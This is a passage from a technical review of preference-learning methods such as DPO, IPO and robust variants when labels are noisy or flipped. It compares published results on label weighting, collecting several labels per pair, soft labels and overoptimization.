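Two studies repeated the comparison with other models. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, trained Llama-2-7B for one epoch on summaries and dialogues. They used GPT-5.1 to compare each method's responses with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the same flipped labels. The win-score is 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for two epochs on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They used a reward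 model to compare its responses with those of a model trained with DPO on the original labels. Only figures in the same row of the table are comparable.

| Study | Flip rate | Measure | DPO | Conservative DPO | IPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues | 40% | average reward | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Qu and colleagues, summaries | 30% | win-score against DPO | 1 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 1.41 |
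| Luo and colleagues | 30% | win rate, percent | 34.5 | 29.9 | – | 40.0 |

In every row, robust DPO beats ordinary DPO, and the methods with finite single-label targets do worse than both. In the first experiment, robust DPO scored 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels.

These results fit the pooled column of the earlier table better than the single-label column. The review task depends on one feature, sentiment, which all the pairs share, so correct labels on other reviews outweigh a flipped label on one. None of these runs lasted long enough to test the unlimited loss. The first made 1.6 passes through the data, and the others made one and two. The constant push in robust DPO should do the most damage in longer training, which the table doesn't cover.

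Some of the deficit of conservative DPO and IPO may also come from an unsuitable β rather than sensitivity to flips. Qu and colleagues used β = 0.1 for every method, but at the same β these two losses are minimized by a much smaller change to the policy. In the pooled example, conservative DPO would reach the correct gap if β were about 40% lower. Both 2026 studies also gave the two corrections the true flip rate, which a developer wouldn't know.

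Smoothing did help in one case, when Chowdhury and colleagues trained a separate reward model on the flipped review labels and then used reinforcement learning. The average reward was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with the conservative loss and 0.94 with the robust loss.

### Whether a larger β helps

The finding that a stronger KL penalty doesn't protect against noise makes sense in both simple cases. For an isolated pair with one label, the DPO target is infinite at any β. For a pool of pairs, random flips already shrink the target for h, as a larger β would, and raising β would only shrink it further. With p* = 0.8, flipping 40% of the labels reduces the target for βh from 1.39 to 0.24, which has the same effect on h as making β nearly six times larger.

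Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev reported what looks like the opposite result in *Learning from Saturated Data* (June 2026). They had Qwen3-1.7B-Base solve easy sums several times, kept those it got right every time, and had it rate its own solutions. They then used DPO to train it to prefer its top-rated solution to its lowest-rated one. The table shows its accuracy on 200 harder sums. All the runs used the same learning rate and four epochs.

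| β | Accuracy, percent |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.1 |
| 0.3 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 12.8 |
| 5 | 13.6 |

The untrained model's score of 10.6% explains much of the contrast. Training at β = 0.1 cut that accuracy in half, so a larger β helped mostly by limiting the damage. Even the best run did worse than fine-tuning on the correct solutions, which gave 14.6%. In the 2024 study, preference training improved the model at every noise rate up to 45%, and keeping the policy closer to its starting point gave up part of that improvement.

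The labels also differed. The small model's rankings of its own solutions had an average correlation of only 0.15 with those of a 30-billion-parameter judge. A model can learn little from such labels, which are closer to the 50% end of the earlier experiment, where DPO made the model slightly worse. A very strong penalty is bound to help there, because it leaves the model as it was before training.

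The results also depend on what the researchers measured. Gao and colleagues scored responses with the gold reward model that had defined the labels, so any progress toward that model's preferences improved the score. Hiss and colleagues compared pairs in which both solutions were correct, then tested arithmetic. Their labels didn't reflect correctness, so a large change in the policy could lower accuracy but was unlikely to raise it.

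A larger penalty β can limit that change much as early stopping does, because training stops short of the infinite target, as in the earlier two-response example. By the time βh reaches 3, the gradient from a label has dropped to about a tenth of its initial size. With β = 0.1, this happens at h = 30, when the odds between the two responses have changed by a factor of 10¹³, while with β = 5 it happens at h = 0.6, before the odds have doubled.

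Hiss and colleagues attribute the need for a large β to noisy labels. This is plausible, but they don't report a matching sweep of β with better labels. Their other experiment suggests that poor labels don't always do such damage. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, DPO with completely random labels left accuracy almost unchanged (67.7%, compared with 67.8% before training). Self-judged labels raised it to 69.3%, even though these labels tended to contradict the stronger judge's. These figures come from the best of several training settings.

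A larger β seems to reduce the harm from labels with little information, but it probably can't recover the information that flips destroy. A developer can find out which case applies by comparing the trained model with the untrained one on the task that matters.

### Weighting each label by its reliability

Several methods from 2026 estimate which labels are likely to be wrong, rather than assuming the same flip rate for all of them. Qu and colleagues multiply each pair's DPO loss by a weight between 0 and 1. A small network computes this weight from how much training has changed the log-probabilities of the two responses. To train the network without clean labels, they translate prompts into Chinese and back, and reward weights that lead the model to make the same choice for both versions of a prompt.

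The weights separated flipped labels from correct ones, but less well as noise increased. On summaries, the average weight was 0.72 for correct labels and 0.33 for flipped ones at a flip rate of 20%, and 0.56 and 0.41 at 40%. On dialogues at 40%, the averages were almost equal, at 0.52 and 0.50. The trained model beat ordinary DPO in 61% to 62% of comparisons on summaries at all three flip rates. At the lowest rate, it lost about 14% and tied the rest. On dialogues, it won 65%, 74% and 41% at the three rates. A fixed rule that uses σ(βh) as the weight did about as well on summaries at 30% flips but much worse at 40%.

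Luo and colleagues let the weight go further, so that it can reverse a label. In their method, RW-DPO, the probability of the observed label is

w·σ(βh) + (1 − w)·σ(−βh).

The method is ordinary DPO at w = 1, the label has no effect at w = 1/2, and the method trains on the opposite label at w = 0. All weights start at 1, so the first run is ordinary DPO. The algorithm then lowers the weight of any label that the trained model contradicts strongly enough, trains again and repeats. A penalty on −log w keeps the other weights at exactly 1.

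The table gives win rates in percent against DPO trained on the original labels. PLC-DPO, another method from 2026, mixes each label with its opposite according to the model's confidence.

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO both held up well, but it isn't clear that finding the flipped labels was the reason. RW-DPO lowered the weight of only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO did just as well, even though its correction fell on flipped labels no more often than chance would predict. The total amount of smoothing doesn't explain the result either. PLC-DPO put about 11% of its weight on reversed labels, while conservative DPO put 10% there at a flip rate of 10% but won only 43.9% of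 the time. Both methods also beat DPO without any added flips, although their accuracy on clean preferences fell slightly.

In simulations where only very clear pairs had flipped labels, RW-DPO caught 95% of the flips and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the correct labels. Real pairs are rarely so clear. Luo and colleagues prove that when flips have a probability of 1/2, any method that judges from one label whether it was flipped will be wrong with a probability of at least 1/(1 + e^|d|), even if the true reward difference d is known. This minimum is 20% when p* = 0.8. Finding every flip among n labels requires reward differences of about log n. For their 20,000 pairs, 99.995% of people would have to agree on every pair.

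At realistic flip rates, a label that contradicts a good model is often correct. With p* = 0.8 and a flip rate of 10%, only 31% of the labels against the majority are flips. The other 69% are minority opinions, and a method that downweights labels the model disagrees with will downweight these too.

Reliability weights don't make the target finite, either. For an isolated pair with one label, the best-fitting gap in RW-DPO is infinite at every fixed weight except 1/2. The gap agrees with the label if the weight is above 1/2 and opposes it if the weight is below. In the method of Qu and colleagues, a positive weight slows the growth of the gap, but the best-fitting gap is still infinite. The theory behind RW-DPO covers the direction of the fitted preferences but not their size. It applies to linear models in which reward differences grow with the dataset, and doesn't cover the settings used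 for the language model.

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) defend against an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. They remove or down-weight the pairs whose flips could affect training most, whether or not the labels look wrong.

On pooled data, weighting can even remove the labels that keep the best-fitting reward finite. In the earlier example of a thousand similar pairs, the fitted model contradicts the 200 minority labels, although none of them is a mistake. If a method dropped or reversed them all, the best-fitting reward for a worked example would rise from 1.39 to infinity.

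## Collecting several labels for each pair

The reward in the worked example stayed finite because the network pooled the 200 minority labels with the other 800. To get a finite estimate from a single pair's labels alone, a developer needs several annotators who don't all agree about that pair. If the total number of labels is fixed, asking ten people about each pair covers a tenth as many pairs as asking one.

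### When more pairs are worth more

Suppose a developer can pay for 1,000 labels on pairs where, overall, 80% of people prefer the response with a worked example. If p* is 0.8 in every pair, the pooled estimate has the same standard error, 0.013, with one label on each of 1,000 pairs as with ten labels on each of 100 pairs.

If p* varies between pairs, more pairs are better. With N pairs and m labels on each, the variance of the pooled share is

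V/N + W/(Nm),

where V is the variance of p* across pairs and W is the average of p*(1 − p*). Extra labels per pair shrink only the second term. If p* is 0.99 in half the pairs and 0.61 in the other half, the standard error is 0.013 with single labels but 0.022 with ten per pair, so the 1,000 labels are worth only about 330 single ones. The repeated labels do show that there are two kinds of pair, which single labels would hide. About 90% of the clear pairs get ten matching labels, compared with fewer than 1% of the others.

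*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion for logistic models trained on N items with m labels each. If the model is correct and uses every label, its error falls in proportion to 1/√(Nm), so only the total number of labels matters. If the model has the wrong form, the error falls in proportion to 1/√N, so more labels on the same items hardly help.

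They also study majority voting, which replaces the m labels with one verdict. This makes the fitted scores too large by a factor that grows with √m. With p* = 0.8 and five annotators, the majority favors y 94% of the time, so a network trained on those verdicts would learn a reward gap of 2.79 instead of 1.39. One advantage of majority voting is that more voters per item improve the model's ability to tell which answer is better, even when the model is wrong.

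*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) also recommends labeling many examples once each if the workers are accurate enough. It addresses workers' mistakes, but a developer who wants p* also has to measure real differences of opinion.

### Fifty thousand labels spent in two ways

In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compared automated raters trained on 5,000 prompts with ten labels each to raters trained on 50,000 prompts with one label each. These raters are language models that read a prompt and two responses and write the probability that people prefer the second.

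On the ten-label data they used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to write the observed share, such as 0.7. On the single labels they used reinforcement learning. The model states a probability q and receives the reward

1 − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the label favors the second response and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier reward. Averaged over the labels that the whole population would give, it equals

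1 − (q − p*)² − p*(1 − p*).

Only the middle term depends on q, so the average is highest at q = p*. If p* is 0.8, a stated probability of 0.8 scores 0.84 on average, while 1 scores 0.80 and 0.5 scores 0.75. Scoring rules with this property are called proper, and they allow a model to learn a probability from single labels, even though no single label shows it.

Li and colleagues also tried a logarithmic reward, log q or log(1 − q) depending on the label. It is proper too, and it is the Bradley–Terry loss with its sign reversed, so a proper rule doesn't prevent overfitting. Both rewards recover p* from single labels only if the rater pools similar pairs. For the logarithmic reward, the researchers clipped q to between 0.001 and 0.999, which limits the implied reward gap to 6.9.

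The table gives results on 1,000 further prompts with ten labels each. Squared error compares the stated probability with the observed share. Calibration error compares the stated probabilities with how often the predicted outcomes occur. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the rater picks the majority's choice. Temperature scaling divides an untrained model's logits by a single number chosen on held-out data.

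| Rater | Gemma 9B, squared error | Calibration error | Agreement | Qwen 7B, squared error | Calibration error | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.116 | 0.129 | 80.7 | 0.178 | 0.210 | 73.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 80.7 | 0.117 | 0.153 | 74.0 |
| 5,000 × 10, supervised | 0.097 | 0.097 | 83.1 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 82.6 |
| 5,000 × 10, with reasoning | 0.103 | 0.111 | 82.1 | 0.103 | 0.110 | 81.2 |
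| 50,000 × 1, Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.088 | 87.1 | 0.089 | 0.102 | 85.8 |
| 50,000 × 1, logarithmic reward | 0.093 | 0.114 | 85.5 | 0.119 | 0.147 | 82.4 |

The Brier reward gave the lowest squared error and the highest agreement on both models. Li and colleagues conclude that collecting one label for each of many pairs is more efficient, and attribute this to the wider variety of prompts. But the logarithmic reward, with the same 50,000 labels, had a higher squared error on Qwen than either supervised version. On Gemma, temperature scaling had the lowest calibration error.

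The comparison changes the training method as well as the data. The researchers didn't use reinforcement learning on the ten-label set or supervised training on the single labels, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the prompts. Supervised training is at a disadvantage here because it treats the probability as text. If the target is 0.7, the loss does not favor an answer of 0.6 over 0.1.

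Calibration error may also mislead, because the outcomes in the study were probably majority verdicts. The Brier scores exceed the squared errors by amounts that vary from method to method, which could hardly happen if the outcomes were individual votes. If the majority prefers y in every pair of some group, a rater that correctly states 0.8 for those pairs looks underconfident.

Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled the training data and these test pairs, each time in the role of a randomly chosen persona, so p* here is a share of simulated people. The researchers also tested the raters on about 1,000 PandaLM pairs that three human experts had judged. The Brier-trained raters agreed with the experts' majority on 73.2% (Gemma) and 73.0% (Qwen) of pairs, and the supervised raters with reasoning agreed on 72.5% and 71.9%. These differences are smaller than the standard error of about 1.4 points, so the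 case for 50,000 single labels is much weaker on human judgments than on simulated ones.

### From three labels to a hundred

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, measured how much each additional label helps when the items stay the same. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and each item had 100 human labels. The baseline model was trained only on each item's most common label. Training on all 100 labels improved on this baseline, and the table shows how much of that improvement remained with fewer labels per item.

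| Labels per item | Matching the human shares | Finding the items people disagree on |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Three raw labels were a much better guide to the human shares than the winning answer in a hundred-person vote. Softening all the winning answers by the same amount also brought predictions closer to the shares, but no amount of softening helped the model find the items people disagree on. Kohli also added a third of an imaginary label to each of the three possible answers, much as Glickman's pseudo-games do for two players. With that addition, ten labels matched the shares almost as well as a hundred.

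Because the set of items was fixed, the curve doesn't show how to divide a fixed budget between more items and more labels per item, which Kohli leaves as an open question. Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation*, tested one division on the same kind of task. From a budget of 150,000 labels, they moved 5,000 from single-label items to 500 items with ten labels each. The model trained on the single labels first, then on the repeated ones. On one test set, its KL divergence from the human shares fell from 0.57 to 0.22, and its accuracy rose from 57.8% to 64.6%.

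Some of this gain may come from the source of the labels, because the repeated labels came from the same collection as the test items and the single labels came from an older one. In a smaller test that used 1,000 labels either way, two labels on each of 500 items gave 61.4% accuracy and one label on each of 1,000 items gave 60.2%. The test set had 500 items, so chance could easily produce that difference.

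Adjusting a trained model's predictions can provide some of the same benefit with less labeling. In the same study, rescaling the predictions of a model trained on single labels removed about three quarters of its extra KL divergence, although choosing the scale required some knowledge of how divided people were. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), which studies ratings of cyberbullying severity, reports that recalibrating a model trained on majority labels closed about half the gap between its predictions and the shares of annotators who chose each rating.

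These results favor labeling most pairs once and a small sample more than once. A developer with 50,000 labels can use 2% of them to label 1,000 pairs a second time. The developer can then estimate, to within about three percentage points, the rate at which two annotators agree, and that rate determines δ for the pairs with one label.

### Putting shares into the DPO loss

When a pair has several labels, the simplest approach is to average the DPO losses for the two possible labels, weighting each by its share of the votes. This is conservative DPO with a measured vote share instead of a guessed flip rate, so the target is again h = logit(p̂)/β. Entering each vote as a separate row in the dataset has the same effect, except that pairs with more votes get more weight.

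A few labels give only a coarse target for βh. With five labels, it is 0.41 after three votes for y, 1.39 after four, and infinite after five. Most datasets with repeated labels have only three to five per item, so unanimous pairs remain common and still need pseudo-games or a penalty.

Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, average the probabilities instead of the losses. Let y be the response with more votes. They replace π(y) with π(y)^p̂ · π(y′)^(1−p̂), and replace π(y′) with the same product with the exponents exchanged. They do the same for the reference policy. Taking logarithms then gives

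loss = −average of log σ(β(2p̂ − 1)h(y, y′)).

The factor 2p̂ − 1 is 1 for a unanimous pair, 0.6 for p̂ = 0.8 and 0 for a tie. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes βh upward when p̂ is 0.8. A negative number means the loss pushes βh downward.

| Current βh | DPO, label 1 | Averaged losses | Averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.09 |
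| 5 | 0.01 | −0.19 | 0.03 |

Both soft-label methods initially push h equally hard, but only averaged losses give it a finite target. With averaged probabilities, the loss keeps falling as h grows for any p̂ above 1/2. A four-to-one vote therefore has an infinite target, just as a single label does, and once βh passes about 1.6, this method increases h faster than ordinary DPO does at the same β. Tied pairs have no effect under averaged probabilities, whereas averaged losses pull them back toward h = 0.

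### A better fit and worse text

Furuta and colleagues nevertheless found that the geometric method produced better text. They trained a small PaLM 2 model and compared its responses with a larger one's. The table gives the small model's win rates in percent. The last row shows results for the planning data without the pairs whose soft label was 0.8 or higher.

| Training data | DPO | Averaged losses | Averaged probabilities |
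|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9 | 17.2 | 19.3 |
| Helpful dialogue | 86.2 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Harmless dialogue | 75.4 | 75.0 | 77.7 |
| Everyday plans | 83.2 | 76.0 | 85.5 |
| Plans, without clear preferences | 84.8 | 68.6 | 86.9 |

The averaged losses did worst on plans but predicted preferences best. On pairs that included plans by GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, DPO's accuracy fell from 94% to 62% and 66%, and the averaged losses had the highest average accuracy of the three methods.

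They explain this as a mismatch between modeling preferences and generating text. In a simulation with 100 possible actions, the averaged losses fitted the preferences accurately, but the policy most often chose a low-reward action because that action was common in the training data. DPO and the geometric method exaggerated the reward differences, which moved the policy toward better actions. The language models in the experiments used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, so the rest of the distribution did not affect their output.

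The two answers about the sky show the same effect. When the reference policy makes the less popular long answer nine times as likely, the correct target at β = 1 still favors the long answer, so greedy decoding always returns it. At β = 0.5, the target favors the short answer by sixteen to nine. Since a smaller β solves the problem, the accurate fit is not its cause. In their main results, Furuta and colleagues sweep β for DPO and the geometric method, which did best at 0.1 and 0.3 respectively, but they show no sweep for the averaged losses.

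The soft labels also came from the probabilities that the larger PaLM 2 model assigned to the two possible answers, not from human votes. The same model judged the final responses. The resulting win rate measures how often that model prefers the policy's responses, not whether the policy reflects how divided people are. An exaggerated reward can raise this win rate.

### Rewards with a mean and a spread

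A soft label of 0.5 can mean that everyone finds the two responses about equally good, or that half of the annotators love one of them and the other half hate it. The Bradley–Terry model gives a reward difference of zero in both cases.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, train reward models that output two numbers for each response, a mean r and a spread s. The value that a random person places on the response then follows a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and

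p*(y ≻ y′) = Φ( (r − r′)/√(s² + s′²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Comparisons alone can't determine the spread, because doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If 80% of people prefer y, the means could be 1.19 apart with both spreads equal to 1, or 5.95 apart with both equal to 5. Asking more annotators would give a more precise estimate of the 80%, but it wouldn't help determine which spread is correct.

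The researchers therefore add two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, for each response. One records whether its quality exceeds a low threshold, and the other whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of people place a response above −1 and 50% place it above 1, its mean quality is 1 and its spread is 2. If 98% place it above −1 instead, the mean is still 1 but the spread falls to 1. In general, the two shares give two equations for the two unknowns, the mean and the spread.

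However, the experiments did not measure these shares. An external reward model or a DeepSeek model scored each response once, and the researchers set the thresholds at chosen quantiles of the scores, so each anchor is a single 0 or 1. For an isolated response, the best fit again has an infinite mean or a spread of zero, so the network has to pool similar responses. The spread it learns from the anchors may mostly reflect how much the external scores vary among similar responses, which need not match human disagreement.

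The team trained on four datasets. Three contain repeated human judgments, and the fourth, PersonalLLM, contains scores from ten reward models. The table shows the percentage accuracy of 3-billion-parameter Llama models on RewardBench, a test of reward models.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, soft labels | 71.7 | 79.4 |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 75.9 | 77.7 |
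| Mean and spread, no anchors | 73.2 | 78.7 |
| Mean and spread, anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4 | 83.8 |

The spread didn't clearly improve results until the anchors were added, as the theory predicts. But the anchors also add a strong model's score for every response, which the other methods in the table didn't have. A Bradley–Terry model given the same scores might have improved too. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the anchored model scored 58.2% after training on MultiPref, below the 59.3% of the ordinary model with soft labels.

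Fang and colleagues then used the MultiPref reward models to train a policy, treating a larger reward model's scores as the true reward. With majority labels, and with the mean-and-spread model without anchors, the true reward soon began to fall. The anchored models performed well throughout training. When they were used to pick the best of several responses, subtracting a multiple of the spread from the mean improved the choice. This resembles the pessimistic methods for rarely compared options, except that the spread is meant to measure disagreement rather than a lack of data.

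### One reward for each point of view

Another way to represent disagreement is to train several reward models and count how many prefer each response. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* calls such an ensemble calibrated if, on every pair, the share of models that prefer y equals the share of annotators who do. Small ensembles can come close, because if each of k models copied the preferences of a randomly chosen annotator, the squared error on any pair would average at most 1/(4k). With 25 models, that bound is 0.01.

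In practice, the method trains one model at a time on the difference between the annotators' share and the current ensemble's share. On four datasets averaging 3.5 to 10 labels per pair, two to four models were enough to match the shares better than any single model that always picks a winner. Such a single model is easy to beat, because even when it picks the majority's choice on a pair with p̂ = 0.8, its squared error is 0.04, while a Bradley–Terry model that predicts 0.8 has none.

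Having few annotators also adds measurement error. With p* = 0.8 and four labels, even a perfectly calibrated ensemble would have an average squared error of 0.04 against the observed share. This term is the same for every ensemble, so it doesn't change which one fits best. The Brier reward can use single labels for the same reason.

The ensemble doesn't guarantee finite reward gaps, because calibration depends only on which response each model ranks higher. A developer who trains a separate policy on each reward still needs a penalty or a bound to limit the gaps.

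### Shares that come from a model

Repeated human labels are expensive, so developers often ask a model for soft scores instead. Kim, Verma and colleagues list three ways to get them in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025). A developer can ask the model the same question many times and average the answers, ask it for a number, or use the probabilities it assigns to the tokens that name the two responses.

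All three measure the model's own uncertainty, which may have little to do with how divided people are. If a judge always favors the longer response, ten queries will give a score of 1 even where people are evenly split. Averaging reduces random variation but not a bias that all the answers share. The order of the responses can also change the score. When Li and colleagues' untrained Qwen rater stated probabilities directly, it picked the same winner in both orders for only half of the pairs. Training with the Brier reward raised that share to 90%.

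Kim and colleagues' method, DPO-PRO, allows for errors in the soft score q by training on the least favorable probability within √(ρq(1 − q)) of q, where ρ is chosen in advance. For q = 0.8 and ρ = 0.1, this margin is 0.13. Once the policy favors y, the soft label drops to 0.67 and the target for βh falls from 1.39 to 0.72. But at q = 1 the margin is zero and the target is infinite, so the method offers no protection where the judge is most overconfident.

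In tests on UltraFeedback, DPO-PRO did worse than DPO when the researchers mixed 30% of the opposite preference into each score, with win rates of 33% to 35% compared with 36%. When they mixed in 60%, DPO-PRO did slightly better, with 28% to 29% compared with 27%. At that level the scores favored the wrong response, so a method that learned less from them had an advantage.

The results were better on a task in which a language model writes rules for allocating health workers' phone calls to mothers. GPT-4o mini judged each pair ten times, and the researchers scored the resulting allocations with human-written rules. Without added noise, DPO scored 5,465, and DPO-PRO's score rose steadily with ρ, from 5,531 at 0.008 to 5,797 at 0.3. One would expect this pattern if ten answers from the same judge overstate how reliable its preference is.

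## How far training can go on a given number of comparisons

Better labels improve the estimate of what people prefer, but a developer must still decide how far to train the policy toward that estimate. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this question for RLHF in 2023, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As training moved the policy away from the reference policy, the gold reward at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence between them, then peaked and fell. DPO has no separate reward model whose errors a policy could exploit, so it wasn't obvious that DPO would show the same pattern.

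### A decline within the first epoch

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They compared DPO, IPO and a hinge loss at seven values of β. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − βh), falls linearly as the log-ratio gap h grows and is zero once h reaches 1/β. They first fine-tuned each model on example summaries, then trained it for one pass through about 92,000 comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo judged each model's summaries of 256 new posts against those in the dataset.

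Under all three losses, quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Most of the weakly penalized 6.9B runs did best a quarter of the way through the epoch and got worse from there. With 128 pairs per step, that checkpoint came after about 180 steps, only 30 steps after the learning rate warmup ended. The team saved only a few checkpoints per run, so the true peak may have come somewhat earlier or later.

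They fitted the results with the curve from the 2023 work,

gain = d(a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants. This curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at a value of d that is e times as large, so the whole gain is gone once the KL divergence is 7.4 times its value at the peak. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well. The data therefore support a hump without singling out this formula.

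The 1B models moved furthest from the reference policy and began to decline almost at once. The 6.9B models declined less, and with IPO they hardly declined at all. IPO also kept the KL divergence lower than the other losses did at the same β.

The hinge loss also has a finite target, yet it overoptimized about as much as DPO, so a finite target can't fully explain IPO's advantage. Updates from thousands of other pairs can push a pair's gap far beyond 1/β. IPO then reduces the gap, whereas the hinge loss is already zero and doesn't correct it.

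Developers check the loss on held-out comparisons to find the peak for reward models. Among language models of the same size, however, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation between the quality of the summaries and either this loss or the accuracy on preferences. With 256 posts, a win rate has a standard error of about three points, so they could have missed a weak relation. Still, a developer who wants to stop at the peak would have to judge the text that the model writes.

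### How fresh labels can do harm

Quality fell before any run repeated a pair, so the decline can't come from training on the same label again, unlike the overfitting that leads developers to train reward models for one epoch. A pair's infinite target can't explain much of the decline either, since a pair that appears once produces only one small update to the model.

When pairs have features in common, their effects on the model add up. The pooled target for the worked examples, 1.39/β, is 139 at β = 0.01. The target policy is extreme even if the estimated preference is accurate. As the model moves toward that policy, it starts to write responses unlike any that annotators compared.

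Length is one such feature. The researchers found that a response's length best predicted the change in its log-probability in the smallest models. But a penalty on length did not remove the hump in the 2.8B model, so length can't be the only feature involved.

Their main explanation is that the losses don't determine the probability of responses that weren't compared, as in the example with five responses. They illustrated this with a small recurrent network that chooses one of 27 paths through a tree. They trained it on three example paths, then repeatedly on a single preference between two of them. Under DPO, IPO and the hinge loss, much of the probability moved to a few paths outside the data, although the details varied from run to run. The experiment shows where probability can go, but because it reused one preference, it doesn't reproduce a decline on fresh labels.

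A second explanation, in an appendix, concerns β. A language model writes one token at a time, and DPO training implicitly gives every unfinished response a value. This value is

β log(average of e^(v/β)),

where v is the estimated value of a continuation and the average is over continuations drawn from the reference policy. Suppose there are 100 equally likely continuations. The estimate is 0 for 99 of them and, by mistake, 1 for the last. The unfinished response then has a value of 0.02 at β = 1, 0.54 at β = 0.1 and 0.95 at β = 0.01. With a weak penalty, one overestimated continuation can determine the value of everything that leads to it, even if no annotator ever saw it. This would account for the worse results at low β, but the researchers did not test it separately from the first explanation.

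*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reports the same problem and proposes a way to slow the drift. It reweights the pairs to account for the growing difference between the current policy and the one that produced the data, and clips the weights. In two epochs of training on summaries with a weak KL penalty, this version of DPO showed no decline and stayed much closer to the reference policy. At β = 0.1, it moved further from the reference policy than the other methods did, and also performed better. At its best setting, it won about 92% of comparisons with the reference summaries, but the method requires choosing a clipping limit.

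### DPO and IPO on other tasks

Summaries test the skill that the labels are about, but training on comparisons can also affect other skills. Jiang, Huang and Wei measured this in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2024), a preprint first posted in 2023. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on math problems and then trained it for one epoch on Anthropic's HH comparisons. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 64.8% to 58.9% with DPO and 58.5% with IPO. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it fell from 17.0% to 12.9% with DPO and 12.2% with IPO. In a similar test, accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible end of a short passage, fell from 84.1% to 80.1% with DPO and 81.7% with IPO.

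IPO's finite target therefore did little to protect these skills. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that neither loss constrains the model outside the compared pairs. Their own method keeps training on the earlier fine-tuning data alongside the preferences, and accuracy on GSM8K rose to 67.1%. The continued practice on the old task is enough to explain that result.

The models may have lost mostly what they had gained from the recent fine-tuning. In another experiment, the same team started from a model they had not fine-tuned on HellaSwag. DPO raised its HellaSwag accuracy from 77.3% to 82.0%, while IPO left it unchanged.

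*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) found no such losses. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes on pairs of their own solutions to GSM8K problems, using the same code, data and β = 0.1 for every method. After training, every 1.5B model's average score on three general benchmarks was within 0.3 points of the original model's. The results may differ because these models were already finished assistants and had no newly taught skill to lose.

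The table compares DPO and IPO across studies, in percent. The GSM8K figures are accuracies and the others are win rates, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Study | Model | Test | Before | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Mistral 7B | GSM8K, after training on dialogue | 64.8 | 58.9 | 58.5 |
| Li | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | GSM8K | 31.2 | 49.1 | 52.2 |
| Li | Qwen 2.5 7B | GSM8K | 75.8 | 83.9 | 81.4 |
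| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Reddit summaries | 35.6 | 91.2 | 91.4 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Arena-Hard | 2.6 | 19.0 | 19.1 |
| Lee and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2 | 26.0 | 40.3 | 35.6 |

The fourth and fifth rows are the fairest comparison. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports each method's best result from a search over at least six values of β and four learning rates. With this tuning, DPO and IPO performed almost equally well. With Mistral 7B, IPO had the highest length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of the eight methods tested.

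The other rows are harder to interpret. A shared β favors neither loss consistently, because the same β means a much smaller step under IPO. In Li's study, IPO led at 1.5B and trailed at 7B, but the 7B figures don't capture the variation between training runs. Li also trained 20 variants of DPO at 1.5B, including IPO and conservative DPO, with five random seeds each. None was significantly better than plain DPO, but the test was so strict that it would have missed gains of several points. Even a variant that scored 4.1 points above DPO did not reach significance.

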